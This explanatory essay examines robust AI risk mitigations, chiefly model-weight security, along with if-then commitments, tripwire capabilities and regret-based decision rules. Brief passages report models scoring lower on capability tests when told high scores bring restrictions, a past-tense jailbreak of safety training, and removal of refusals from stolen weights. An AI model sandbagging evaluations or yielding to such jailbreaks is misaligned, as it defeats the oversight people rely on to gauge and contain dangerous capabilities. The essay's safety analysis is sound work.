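# Risk mitigations that help against many unforeseen AI threats, with the security of model weights as the main example

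## Threats, mitigations and the limits of foresight

Some of the measures that developers and governments use to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) work against only one known danger. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, for example, does nothing about automated fraud. Other measures work against many dangers, perhaps including some that nobody has described yet. A measure that remains worthwhile across a wide range of possible dangers is called a robust mitigation, and the usual example is strong security for a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. The case for adopting robust mitigations early starts from the fact that nobody can list the dangers of AI with much confidence.

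### Weights, threat models and mitigations

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one part of the network affects another, and training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the outputs. General-purpose models have billions or trillions of weights, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts.

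Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. In an interview excerpted in 80,000 Hours' podcast compilation *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Sella Nevo, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. He put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). Both models are old now, but the gap between these costs shows why weights are worth stealing. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor it, and can also train it further.

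A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a detailed example. In it, someone with a college education but no relevant expertise wants to build a chemical or biological weapon, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. Few people have the necessary expertise, and even fewer also want to use it this way. A sufficiently capable AI model could take the place of an expert by answering questions during the work and diagnosing problems from photographs. The novice could then make the weapon and release it.

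Any step in this chain might fail. Karnofsky notes that tight controls on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis could make the weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice. A threat model also doesn't have to involve an attacker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defines a "threat source" as any "origin or agent that could trigger harmful outcomes" through interaction with a model, which covers unexpected model behaviour and operating failures as well as attackers.

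A mitigation is a measure that lowers the chance of a harm or its size. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) sorts mitigations into deployment, security and societal readiness, which fits the novice's case well. Deployment mitigations keep the novice from getting dangerous help through the developer's own service. The developer trains the model to refuse, monitors requests and restricts users who keep setting off the monitors. Security mitigations keep anyone from stealing the model. Societal readiness means preparing the world outside the company so that even a person with full access to the capability cannot do severe harm. Controls on weapon materials would help here.

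Deployment mitigations depend on the security of the weights. Refusal training works by changing the weights, and Karnofsky points out that anyone who holds them may be able to undo it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that when developers publish a model's weights, a malicious user can secretly switch off outside monitoring and filters, train away the safety behaviour, or add harmful capabilities. A thief who copies unpublished weights can do the same. The novice in the threat model could therefore either trick the developer's service into helping or use a copy of the model that somebody else has stolen and stripped of its refusals.

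### Commitments that wait for a tripwire

Strict mitigations cost money and slow research, and developers would rather not apply them to models that pose no danger. The if-then commitment is an attempt to have the protection only when it matters. In Karnofsky's formula, "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", and the developer delays deployment or further development if Y is not ready. The idea was in circulation a year before his paper. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a group of researchers had called on the major companies to promise specific safety measures in case specific "red-line" capabilities appeared in their systems, as a bridge until regulation was complete. By Bengio and colleagues' count, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and promises of this form are a key part of such documents. (Anthropic,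 one of the leading developers, substantially revised its own in 2026.)

Karnofsky is not neutral on this subject, because he helped develop the if-then approach in 2023 and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, who is the president of Anthropic. He discloses the marriage and the financial interest at the end of the paper.

In the case of the novice and the weapon, the tripwire for his commitment is a model's ability to advise such a person so well that an attempt to make and release a catastrophically damaging weapon would have a substantial chance of success; he suggests more than 10 percent. The developer may deploy a model with this ability only if a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. The developer must also store the weights so that a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer who can do neither should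 not deploy the model, or even keep it.

Nobody can run the ideal test of whether a model has reached the tripwire, which would give determined novices equipment and the model, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group that had only search engines and textbooks. Karnofsky describes approximations, such as laboratory work on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous pathogen, or tests built from transcripts of human experts advising novices. When he wrote, most evaluators used simpler question sets that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is probably a long way from the tripwire. One that does well may or may not have reached it, so some developers leave a buffer and act when a model seems to be getting close.

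Such commitments appeal partly because people can sign up without agreeing on when the dangers will arrive. Chris Painter is policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and helped to formulate the first policies of this kind. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) argued that a person who thinks the dangers are far off or bogus has no reason to object, because the commitment never triggers if that person is right. Karnofsky makes nearly the same point but acknowledges that the developer still has to pay for the evaluations.

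This is a real advantage, but it helps only with timing. Someone still has to specify the dangerous capability, devise a test for it and pick a response that will work, all before a model with that capability exists. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, compared the task with designing high-containment biology laboratories, whose safety levels loosely inspired Anthropic's. Designers of those laboratories can read studies of the organisms to be held there, but with AI, Wiblin said, "you're dealing with something that doesn't exist".

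Instead of guessing at future threats, one could adapt as problems appear. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky said he was "very sympathetic" to people who prefer this approach and that it is usually the right one, but he made an exception for AI because of its speed. If capabilities can jump within months while a good mitigation takes years to build, anyone who waits for the problem to appear will be too late.

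### An unsettled list of dangers

The companies' frameworks differ on what to guard against. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI covered those and AI systems that improve themselves. Google DeepMind also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. The chip maker NVIDIA listed unlawful discrimination at scale, which most of the others left out.

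The lists also change. Painter recalls that the first policies left out automated AI research. Some of them instead referred to autonomous replication, meaning a model that spreads across the internet and pays for its own computing through fraud. He came to worry more about systems that do AI research, because a developer whose models can improve themselves can no longer say with confidence what those models are unable to do. People whose job was to think about dangerous capabilities took about two years to make this revision.

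Experts disagree even more sharply about how large some of the dangers are. The clearest case is loss of control, in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The timing is also uncertain. Karnofsky said in 2023 that systems able to do roughly what human researchers do might be 30 years away or only a few.

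Assessments changed quickly even for the threat of a novice building a weapon with a model's help, which is probably the most closely studied threat model. In September 2024 Karnofsky wrote that the best models probably lacked the ability to provide that help. During 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could no longer rule it out. This was a success for the if-then method, since the evaluators were watching the right capability. It also shows that there may be little time between judging that models probably lack a capability and being unable to rule it out.

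Testing is of limited use against capabilities that nobody thought to watch. Researchers got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, and Bengio and colleagues use this to illustrate their view that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail. A more troubling result for if-then commitments is that, in some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A model that does this could reach a capability threshold without triggering the commitment tied to it.

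Policymakers therefore face what the same report calls an evidence dilemma. They may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, but the harm may come first if they wait for conclusive data. Karnofsky concedes that the most important dangers may turn out to be ones that get little attention today, or that no one has thought of, and that current commitments might then look irrelevant.

### The argument for weight security

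Bengio and colleagues define risk mitigation as reducing "identified risks", but they add that some of the methods they describe, including access controls, continuous monitoring and layered defences, can also reduce some unexpected risks. Karnofsky makes a stronger version of this point in answering an objection he raises himself. He writes that many different threat models call for similar mitigations, such as strong security for model weights, and he finds it plausible that these would be "robustly useful for risks that are not yet on anyone's radar". On this view, a developer who is wrong about the tripwire may still have the right protection.

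The passage is two sentences long and carefully hedged, but he had been circling the idea for some time. In the 2023 interview he said that people should be able to get behind safety standards "no matter what risk you're worried about", because everyone has reason to want developers to measure a risk before they deploy a system that carries it. Later in the same conversation he used almost the same words about security. He ran through an odd assortment of worries: misaligned AI, dangerous weapons, the way an AI makes decisions in unusual strategic situations, the mistreatment of digital minds. In every case, he argued, you would not want just anyone to be able to steal the system and retrain it as they liked. Security therefore seemed to him "quite robustly important". (Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Karnofsky cofounded, was at the time the largest funder of 80,000 Hours.)

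In an 80,000 Hours interview with Tantum Collins, a specialist in AI policy, Wiblin suggested that a broad coalition might form around requiring strict security for the leading AI models. He said that people concerned with national security do not want dangerous technology to reach terrorists or hostile states, and that people concerned with extinction want much the same. Most others, he thought, would consider such security good or at worst neutral. Collins said he thought this was "totally right".

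These claims are easy to confuse. Wiblin and Collins were talking about agreement among people who each have a specific worry. Karnofsky in 2023 was talking about a range of already identified worries that one person might hold at once. Only the 2024 paper extends the benefit to threats that nobody had identified when the developer chose the mitigation.

None of the three set the reasoning out step by step. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

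1. Many threats share a step: someone who should not have the weights gets access to them.
2. There is no easy way round that step. A person who fails to steal the weights cannot readily get the same capability from another source.
3. Security can block the step, at least against many attackers. It need not be perfect, and Karnofsky stressed in 2023 that a state which still succeeds, but only after extra months and at some risk of getting caught, has gained less than it would have from an easy theft.
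4. Threats that nobody has listed yet are likely to share the step as well.
5. The cost of the security is bearable, and the security makes no threat much worse.

Strong security for model weights is worth building before anyone knows which threat will materialise, so developers have no reason to wait for a specific warning sign before they start.

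## What makes a mitigation robust

Karnofsky suggested that measures such as weight security might be "robustly useful", but he did not say how many dangers a measure has to cover, or how much good it has to do, to qualify. At a minimum, it should be worth its cost even if the threat models behind it are wrong or incomplete. To test for this, a developer needs a way to weigh a measure's benefits against its cost, and a way to choose between measures when nobody trusts the estimates.

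### Net benefit

The expected loss from a threat is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, so a 1 percent chance of $100 billion in damage counts as an expected loss of $1 billion. Adding up what a mitigation removes from the expected loss of every threat, and subtracting what it costs, gives its net benefit:

Net benefit = Σᵢ (Lᵢ × rᵢ) − C

Here Lᵢ is the expected loss from threat i without the measure, rᵢ is the share of that loss the measure removes, and C is the cost.

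In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) uses a similar test to decide which dangers justify expensive precautions. The expected damage they prevent should outweigh both their expense and the delays they cause to beneficial uses of AI, which makes this "a high bar". He also considers how other people would respond to a threat. If a model turned out to be very useful for fraud, early incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, before the damage grew too large. L should therefore be the loss that would remain after such responses, because including harm that the banks would have prevented anyway would overstate the measure's benefit.

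This formula separates a mitigation's breadth, strength and sign, which people often confuse. Breadth is the number of threats for which r is above zero, and strength is how large r is for each of them. Tight controls on a single pathogen might be strong and narrow, while general security training for staff is probably broad and weak. Sign is whether r is negative for any threat, which would mean that the measure makes that threat worse. For example, extreme secrecy around a model might protect its weights but keep outside researchers from finding its faults.

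The remaining property is dependence on forecasts, or how much the net benefit changes if the estimates of L are wrong. This matters because, as Karnofsky (2025) writes in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, many potential risks from AI have not emerged yet but could emerge quickly. If a measure removes the same share r of every loss, the formula reduces to r × (total loss) − C. The developer then needs a rough estimate of the total loss but does not need to know which threat will cause most of it.

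A measure is robust over a given set of threat models if its net benefit is positive in all of them. Breadth usually helps, but a narrow measure is also robust if the one threat it addresses is large in every model. A broad measure is not robust if it costs too much or makes one threat much worse. It makes little sense to call a measure robust without saying which threat models the claim covers.

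### A narrow measure against a broad one

A hypothetical example shows how a broad measure can prevent more loss than a narrow one. A developer expects losses of 40, 30 and 20, in arbitrary units, from threats A, B and C, and allows another 10 for threats nobody has listed. It has enough staff for only one of two measures, each costing 5. The narrow measure removes 90 percent of the loss from A and has no effect on the other threats, so it prevents a loss of 36. The broad measure removes 40 percent of every loss, including the loss from unlisted threats, so it prevents a loss of 40.

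If the estimates are right, the narrow measure has a net benefit of 0.9 × 40 − 5 = 31 and the broad one has 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35, a small difference given how rough the estimates are. If the loss from A is really 80, the narrow measure has a net benefit of 67, against 51 for the broad one. But the developer may have focused on the wrong threats. If A, B and C are really 10 each and the unlisted threats are 70, the net benefit of the narrow measure falls to 4, while that of the broad one is still 35.

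Both measures have a positive net benefit in all three cases, so both are robust over this small range, though the narrow one has little margin. Its net benefit would turn negative if the loss from A fell below about 5.6, while the broad measure's would do so only if all the losses together fell below 12.5. The definition excludes measures whose net benefit may not be positive, but a developer choosing between two robust measures needs a further rule.

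### Minimax regret

One such rule comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. For each possible state of the world, Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a revised edition of a book from 1954, takes the best result that any available act could have achieved and subtracts the result of the act actually chosen. Many writers call this difference regret. Savage preferred "loss", because he found "regret" too emotional and thought it might suggest that the person always discovers the mistake. In symbols, with I(f, i) for the result of act f in state i:

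Regret(f, i) = max over all acts g of I(g, i) − I(f, i)

The minimax rule is to find each act's largest regret and choose the act for which it is smallest. In the example, the developer gets these figures:

| Case | Narrow: net benefit | Broad: net benefit | Narrow: regret | Broad: regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimates correct | 31 | 35 | 4 | 0 |
| A is really 80 | 67 | 51 | 0 | 16 |
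| A, B and C are 10 each, unlisted 70 | 4 | 35 | 31 | 0 |

The largest regret is 31 for the narrow measure and 16 for the broad one, so a developer who follows the rule chooses the broad measure. (Savage also allows mixtures, in which a weighted coin decides. The best mixture here gives the narrow measure a chance of about 34 percent and brings the largest expected regret down to 10.6.)

Now suppose the broad measure does nothing against unlisted threats but still removes 40 percent of the losses from A, B and C, and everything else stays the same.

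| Case | Narrow: net benefit | Broad: net benefit | Narrow: regret | Broad: regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimates correct | 31 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| A is really 80 | 67 | 47 | 0 | 20 |
| A, B and C are 10 each, unlisted 70 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The largest regrets are now 3 for the narrow measure and 20 for the broad one, so the choice reverses in favor of the narrow measure. The switch happens when the broad measure removes about 21 percent of the unlisted loss, roughly half the share it removes for listed threats. In this example, the case for the broad measure depends on unlisted threats resembling the listed ones closely enough for it to work against both, which only evidence can establish, not a decision rule.

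The three cases leave out the possibility that the developer has listed the right threats but ranked them wrongly, so that A is really 10 and B is 80. The broad measure is then worth 39, even if it does nothing against unlisted threats, and the narrow one is worth 4. Adding this case to the table raises the narrow measure's largest regret to 35, which makes the broad measure the better choice again. Breadth therefore has some value as insurance against misjudging known threats, but Karnofsky's claim about risks that no one has noticed yet needs the stronger premise.

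Savage argued for minimising the largest regret rather than choosing the measure with the least bad worst case, which is how the statistician Abraham Wald had stated his minimax rule. His example was a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1. Using it means a loss of 10 from injuries if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. Anyone who looks only at the worst outcome will replace the ladder, even after a test that is right nine times in ten says it is sound, because acting on the test still leaves a small chance of injury. The regret rule favours following the test, because the largest expected regret from doing so is 0.9, while replacing the ladder regardless of the test has a regret of 2 if it was sound.

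The two rules also disagree about the altered example. The worst net benefit is 7 for the broad measure and 4 for the narrow one, so a developer who looked only at worst cases would choose the broad measure. That choice would improve the worst outcome by 3 but risk giving up 20.

Savage thought his own rule was a poor general principle. He imagined an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under the minimax rule, a person would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, although betting against obsolescence was obviously sound. The rule ignores what people know about probabilities, so it treats the case in which unlisted threats make up most of the danger the same as the case in which the developer's estimates are correct.

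Another statistician, Herman Chernoff, raised probably the most damaging objection, that adding an option nobody chooses can reverse the choice between the others. Savage compared this to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys duck instead of chicken. If the first table also included a thorough measure that eliminates A, B and C completely, does nothing about unlisted threats and costs 40, its net benefits would be 50, 90 and −10. The largest regrets would become 31 for the narrow measure, 39 for the broad one and 45 for the thorough one. The developer should then switch from the broad measure to the narrow one, even though the added measure ranks last.

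Savage accepted the objection. He replied that nobody he knew of claimed the rule selects the best act, and that it is at most a rule of thumb for situations too vague for anything better. He thought it most acceptable when the largest regret is small compared with what other serious options put at risk, since one can then tell a critic exactly how little there is to lose. He later listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics, in the preface to the 1972 edition. Here the largest regret is 16 and net benefits range from 4 to 67, so the regret is not small enough to make using the rule very comfortable.

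Savage also gave the rule a second reading that suits arguments about AI. He replaced the possible states of the world with the members of a group, such as a jury, who share values but disagree about probabilities. Each member judges how much worse each proposed act is than the one they would have chosen, and the group picks the act whose largest such loss is smallest. The three cases in the table could then represent three experts with different views of the dangers. But Savage pointed out that under this rule one person's opinion counts as much as an opinion held by a hundred, and that members can gain influence by misstating their beliefs.

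### Robust decision making

Half a century later, Lempert, Popper and Bankes at RAND built a more elaborate method on the same idea of regret. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) presents it as a way to plan under what they call deep uncertainty, where analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. Disputes about AI risk frequently involve all three.

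Their method, robust decision making, starts with a computer model that generates a very large number of possible futures. The analysts calculate the regret of each strategy in each future, often using several ways of valuing the result. A robust strategy is one with small regret over a wide range of futures and values. The analysts then search for futures in which the leading strategy does badly and use those failures to design a better one. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), describes the same loop for a flood wall: planners test the available designs against many futures, think of new configurations and test again.

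The RAND book applies the method to economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. No fixed strategy did well in every future. A rigid emissions target severely damaged the economies of poorer countries in futures where meeting it was very expensive. The most robust strategy, Safety Valve, set a target but relaxed it whenever the annual cost went above 1 percent of GDP. It still had high regret in 51 of the 2,278 futures sampled.

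Lempert and colleagues then reversed the usual order of decision analysis. They calculated how likely the bad futures would have to be before another strategy became the better choice, rather than first asking experts how likely those futures were. Each bad future would have to be nearly ten times as likely as any other future. Decision-makers could then judge whether they believed that.

This calculation also works for the narrow and broad measures. In the original example, the broad measure does worse by 16 when A is 80, and better by 4 and 31 in the other two cases. The developer should therefore prefer it unless the case with the larger A seems more than about 2.2 times as likely as each of the others. If the broad measure does nothing against unlisted threats, this threshold drops to 0.15, and the narrow measure is the better choice unless a large A seems quite improbable. The threshold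 shows how likely a large A must be to justify choosing the narrow measure, which the largest regret alone does not show.

The method still depends on which futures the analysts include. Lempert and colleagues say that it is most vulnerable when the set of futures is not diverse enough, and that leaving out an important future is worse than including a few impossible ones. To deal with surprises, they asked a panel of RAND experts for some that might defeat Safety Valve. The panel suggested a technological leap, a global epidemic and a future generation that lives in a virtual world and cares about nothing familiar to people today. Safety Valve mostly survived. With the technological leap included, the break-even odds fell from nearly ten to about five. Lempert and colleagues concede, however, that with more time or a more flexible model the panel would undoubtedly have found something that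 called the strategy into question. The exercise also could not test surprises that none of the experts thought of.

*Shaping the Future*, a later *Scientific American* article by Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), described the aim as finding policies that "work well no matter what happens", which is a stronger claim than the book makes.

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) worry that the method relies on the probabilities it is supposed to do without. Saying that a strategy does well in most futures requires counting them, which seems to treat each as equally likely. In the example, the broad measure is better in two cases out of three. But if the developer splits the case in which A is 80 into five versions, with A at 76, 78, 80, 82 and 84, the narrow measure is better in five cases out of seven, although nobody has learned anything about the threats. Mogensen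 and Thorstad think this objection may be answerable. Minimax regret mostly avoids this problem, because repeating a case does not change the largest regret.

They also ask why a strategy should only have to do well enough. One could want the most robust strategy available, and the RAND book gives no rule for how small a "small regret" has to be. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) builds the threshold into its definition: decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. But the choice of threshold can change which option is best. In the original example, if the developer needs a net benefit of at least 30, the broad measure succeeds in all three cases and the narrow one in two. If the developer needs at least 60, the narrow measure succeeds in one case and the broad one in none.

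One argument for robust strategies is that a strategy that does acceptably in every scenario people have considered is also more likely to avoid catastrophe in scenarios they haven't considered. This is close to the premise about unlisted threats. Mogensen and Thorstad mention the argument in a footnote and say they are not sure they would endorse it. There is also no track record to settle the question, because the long-run consequences of decisions made with the method have not yet occurred.

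### Neighbouring ideas

The older idea closest to robustness is probably all-hazards emergency planning. Planners prepare for tasks that recur in most disasters, such as warning, moving and sheltering people and treating the injured, and add short supplements for needs specific to one hazard, such as decontamination after a chemical leak. This approach is robust in the sense used here, and to some extent it covers disasters that nobody foresaw, because injured people need treatment whatever injured them. Emergency plans deal mostly with consequences, which are similar across many causes and which planners have seen many times. Weight security intervenes earlier, by blocking a step on the way to the harm, so it helps only with threats that depend on that step.

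Defence in depth means placing several barriers against the same threat, so that one can hold when another fails. If the narrow and broad measures work independently, using both removes 94 percent of the loss from A, because the narrow measure removes 90 percent and the broad one removes 40 percent of what remains. However, the barriers may all be narrow. Ten filters for questions about nerve agents would add depth but provide very little protection against other threats.

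A "no-regret" measure, in the usual policy sense, is worth adopting even if the feared danger never materialises, because its other benefits justify it. Routine software updates are an example for most companies, which face ordinary criminals every day. Robustness is a weaker requirement, since a robust measure may be a pure loss if every threat is imaginary. The name "no-regret" is also slightly misleading, because such a measure can have high regret in Savage's sense if it replaces a much better one.

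The precautionary principle is, roughly, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm. It concerns how much evidence people need before they act and gives little help in choosing what to do. A developer could use it to justify an expensive, narrow measure against one speculative danger.

Option value is the value of being able to decide later, with more information. Lempert and colleagues mention real options analysis, which values this flexibility using methods developed for financial options. Keeping a model's weights private has option value because the developer can still publish them later but cannot take them back once they are published. Other robust measures may have no option value, such as a permanent structure that works against every flood but cannot be undone.

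Flexibility is nonetheless one of the most common ways to achieve robustness, as Safety Valve showed, which complicates the argument for acting early. An if-then commitment is itself an adaptive strategy, because the developer plans to do more when the evidence changes. Securing weights early is better than waiting mainly when the warning comes too late, as Karnofsky feared.

### Two hard cases

A complete halt to AI development would be about as broad as a mitigation can be. Suppose it removes 95 percent of every loss in the example and costs 200, because people give up the benefits of more advanced AI. Its net benefits in the three original cases are then −105, −67 and −105. Despite its breadth and strength, it is not robust by the definition, because it is not worth its cost in any of them. A halt by only the more careful developers might also increase losses rather than reduce them.

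Many people who favour a halt would say that the possible losses are far larger than these numbers assume. If every loss is ten times the original estimate, the halt is worth 750 and the broad measure 395. Adding this case to the table makes the largest regret 355 for the broad measure and 140 for the halt, so a developer who follows the minimax rule now supports the halt, however improbable the new case is. Lempert and colleagues list this sensitivity to unlikely disasters among the faults of Savage's rule. If the new case and the original estimate are the only possibilities, the halt has the higher expected net benefit only when the probability of the new case is above about 28 percent. The disagreement over a halt is therefore largely about the size and probability of the worst losses, and calling the broad measure robust does not resolve it. Even with the new case included, the halt fails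 the definition, because it loses heavily in the other three cases.

A cheap measure that helps a little everywhere poses the opposite problem. If it removes 2 percent of every loss and costs 1, its net benefits are 1, 1.8 and 1, so it is robust by the definition but nearly useless. Choosing it instead of the broad measure would be a serious mistake, with a regret of 34 if the original estimates are correct. Adding it to other protections may be worthwhile, but its benefit shrinks as more of them go in. With the broad measure already in place, it adds 0.2 under those estimates. With the narrow measure in place too, it no longer covers its cost. A long list of robust measures may therefore provide very little protection, and a developer should test each small measure against the losses that remain.

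Karnofsky thinks developers can adopt quick, cheap measures as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible, without an elaborate commitment. He instead lists strong security for model weights among the challenging mitigations that suit if-then commitments, because it could take a great deal of planning and preparation. The breadth of its protection is a reason to start preparing early, but the benefit still has to be large enough to justify a substantial cost, and that depends first on how many threats really require access to the weights.

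## Why many threats depend on access to the weights

The first premise in the case for weight security is that many threats depend on someone gaining unauthorized access to the weights. Karnofsky's December 2024 paper on tripwires is a convenient test of this premise because it describes six capabilities that could justify expensive precautions and suggests mitigations for each. Weight security is listed for all six, though only conditionally for three. The thieves it would have to stop range from terrorist groups to strong espionage services.

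### Six dangerous capabilities

A novice who wants to build a chemical or biological weapon with a model's help needs a model that will answer dangerous questions. A stolen model will do so once somebody removes its refusals. The novice doesn't have to be the thief, because stolen files can spread. Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model on request, and within a couple of weeks someone had put a copy online for anyone to download. Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, which studies how AI could help attackers, recalled this leak in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, an interview with Filan.

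Karnofsky thinks a weapon of this kind could plausibly do trillions of dollars of damage, based on estimates of what COVID-19 cost. He names the same two mitigations as in his earlier if-then commitment, reliable refusals and secure storage of the weights. The capability may already exist. According to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Mythos and Fable 5 that the model meets the company's threshold for developing known types of chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones.

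A more advanced model could help states as well as novices. Karnofsky's tripwire is the ability to bring several moderately resourced weapons programs up to the standard of a well-funded team of top experts in 2023. Recruiting such experts for a secret project is difficult and risky, and a model would make it less necessary. More countries might then develop weapons of mass destruction in secret, which would raise the chance of war or an accidental release. The mitigations are the same as for novices, but they would have to withstand concerted, state-supported attempts to steal the model or jailbreak it (get past its refusals with carefully chosen prompts).

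In cyber operations, the tripwire is a model that could make a moderately resourced state as good at remote hacking as the top intelligence services. Such a state could attack power and water plants at scale or steal large amounts of classified information. It could also steal more AI models, so one successful theft might make the next one easier. But the model might help defenders just as much, by finding and fixing weaknesses first. Karnofsky therefore suggests studying the balance between attack and defence before the developer deploys the model widely or builds a more powerful one. Depending on the result, the developer might need very strong weight security and very reliable refusals.

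Karnofsky treats the discovery of software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker into a system, as a separate capability. It may do little harm alone, since software companies could use the same model to find and repair flaws. It becomes more dangerous if attackers find valuable flaws faster than anyone can repair them, or if a state runs stolen weights in private and keeps its findings secret. His benchmark for the damage is NotPetya, a 2017 attack that relied largely on two tools for exploiting such flaws and cost an estimated $10 billion. He thinks the case for expensive precautions is probably weaker for both cyber capabilities than for some of the others.

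The assessment he asked for is now a practical matter. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework.

Persuasion fits the premise least well. The tripwire is a dramatic increase in how much persuasion a dollar buys, measured for example in votes changed. When Karnofsky wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibited the use of their models for political persuasion. If models became very good at it, this ban would give people willing to break the rules, including by stealing weights, an advantage they could use to sway elections. A developer could remove the advantage by letting everyone use the model for persuasion, since a thief would then gain little that a paying customer did not already have.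 Karnofsky thinks this may sometimes be the best mitigation, although it could make it easier to turn wealth into political power. Weight security matters mainly if the developer restricts the capability, and it would then have to stop fairly determined states.

Companies also disagree about whether persuasion belongs on the list. OpenAI left it out of its revised Preparedness Framework because it judged that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. In the post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this argument entirely unconvincing.

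The last capability, automated AI research, has the highest stakes. A model crosses this tripwire if it can do all the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress in some other way. Karnofsky guessed that the leading teams had no more than a few hundred people each, and that such a model could add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of people. Progress might then be so fast that the other five capabilities, and new ones, arrived before anyone had prepared for them. A state-backed program that was far behind could steal the weights and quickly become competitive with the rest of the world. Karnofsky would ideally want security that withstands well-resourced attacks from strong espionage programs.

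| Capability | What stolen weights provide | Does Karnofsky call for weight security? | Thief to stop | Other mitigations he names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic chemical and biological weapons advice | An expert adviser without refusals | Yes | Terrorist individual or group | Reliable refusals; controls on materials and DNA synthesis |
| Advanced weapons development | A substitute for a team of top experts | Yes | Thief with state support | Reliable refusals that resist state-backed attempts |
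| Broad cyber operations | The skills of a top intelligence service, and help in stealing the next model | Depends on whether the model favours attack or defence | Group with state-level support | Assessment before wide deployment; reliable refusals |
| Discovery of software vulnerabilities | A private supply of unrepaired flaws | Depends on the same assessment | Group with state-level support | As for broad cyber operations |
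| Persuasion | A tool that law-abiding rivals cannot use | Only if the developer restricts the capability | Fairly determined state | Closer review; reliable refusals, or open access for everyone |
| Automated AI research | A way to catch up with the leading developers | Yes | Strong espionage program | Regulatory oversight; international coordination; a plan for misaligned AI |

### The same measure at different strengths

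The table supports weight security as a type of measure, but how much security a developer needs depends on the attacker. A state might easily break into storage that a terrorist group could not. A developer that prepares only for the novice's threat model would have far too little security against the threat from automated AI research.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a minimum level of security for each dangerous capability. It uses RAND's five-level scale, on which each level should stop a stronger attacker than the level below. For models that could give serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team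 trying to improve AI capabilities. This ordering agrees with Karnofsky's, with automated research at the top.

Google and Karnofsky differ on cyber capabilities. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, which is Karnofsky's reason for considering very strong security. But it recommends a level aimed at weaker thieves, because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage and stricter security slows innovation. Google may also recommend too little security at the top of its scale. In the talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo said that a company would need level 5 to be secure against China, whereas Google recommends level 4 even for full automation.

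Google's reasoning about weapons also has a gap. Google argues that people with few resources, who would gain the most from a model's advice, are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. That is probably true, but a more capable group could steal and publish them, as the LLaMA leak suggests. The level of security should therefore depend on who might steal and release the model, as well as on who would benefit from it.

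The six rows are not a survey of AI risk, because Karnofsky included a capability only if reducing the risk might require challenging mitigations. Strong weight security is one of his three examples of such mitigations. He also looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. These rules would exclude many dangers unrelated to theft, such as harms that a simple fix could prevent. The list shows that several very large threats involve access to the weights, but not what share of all threats do.

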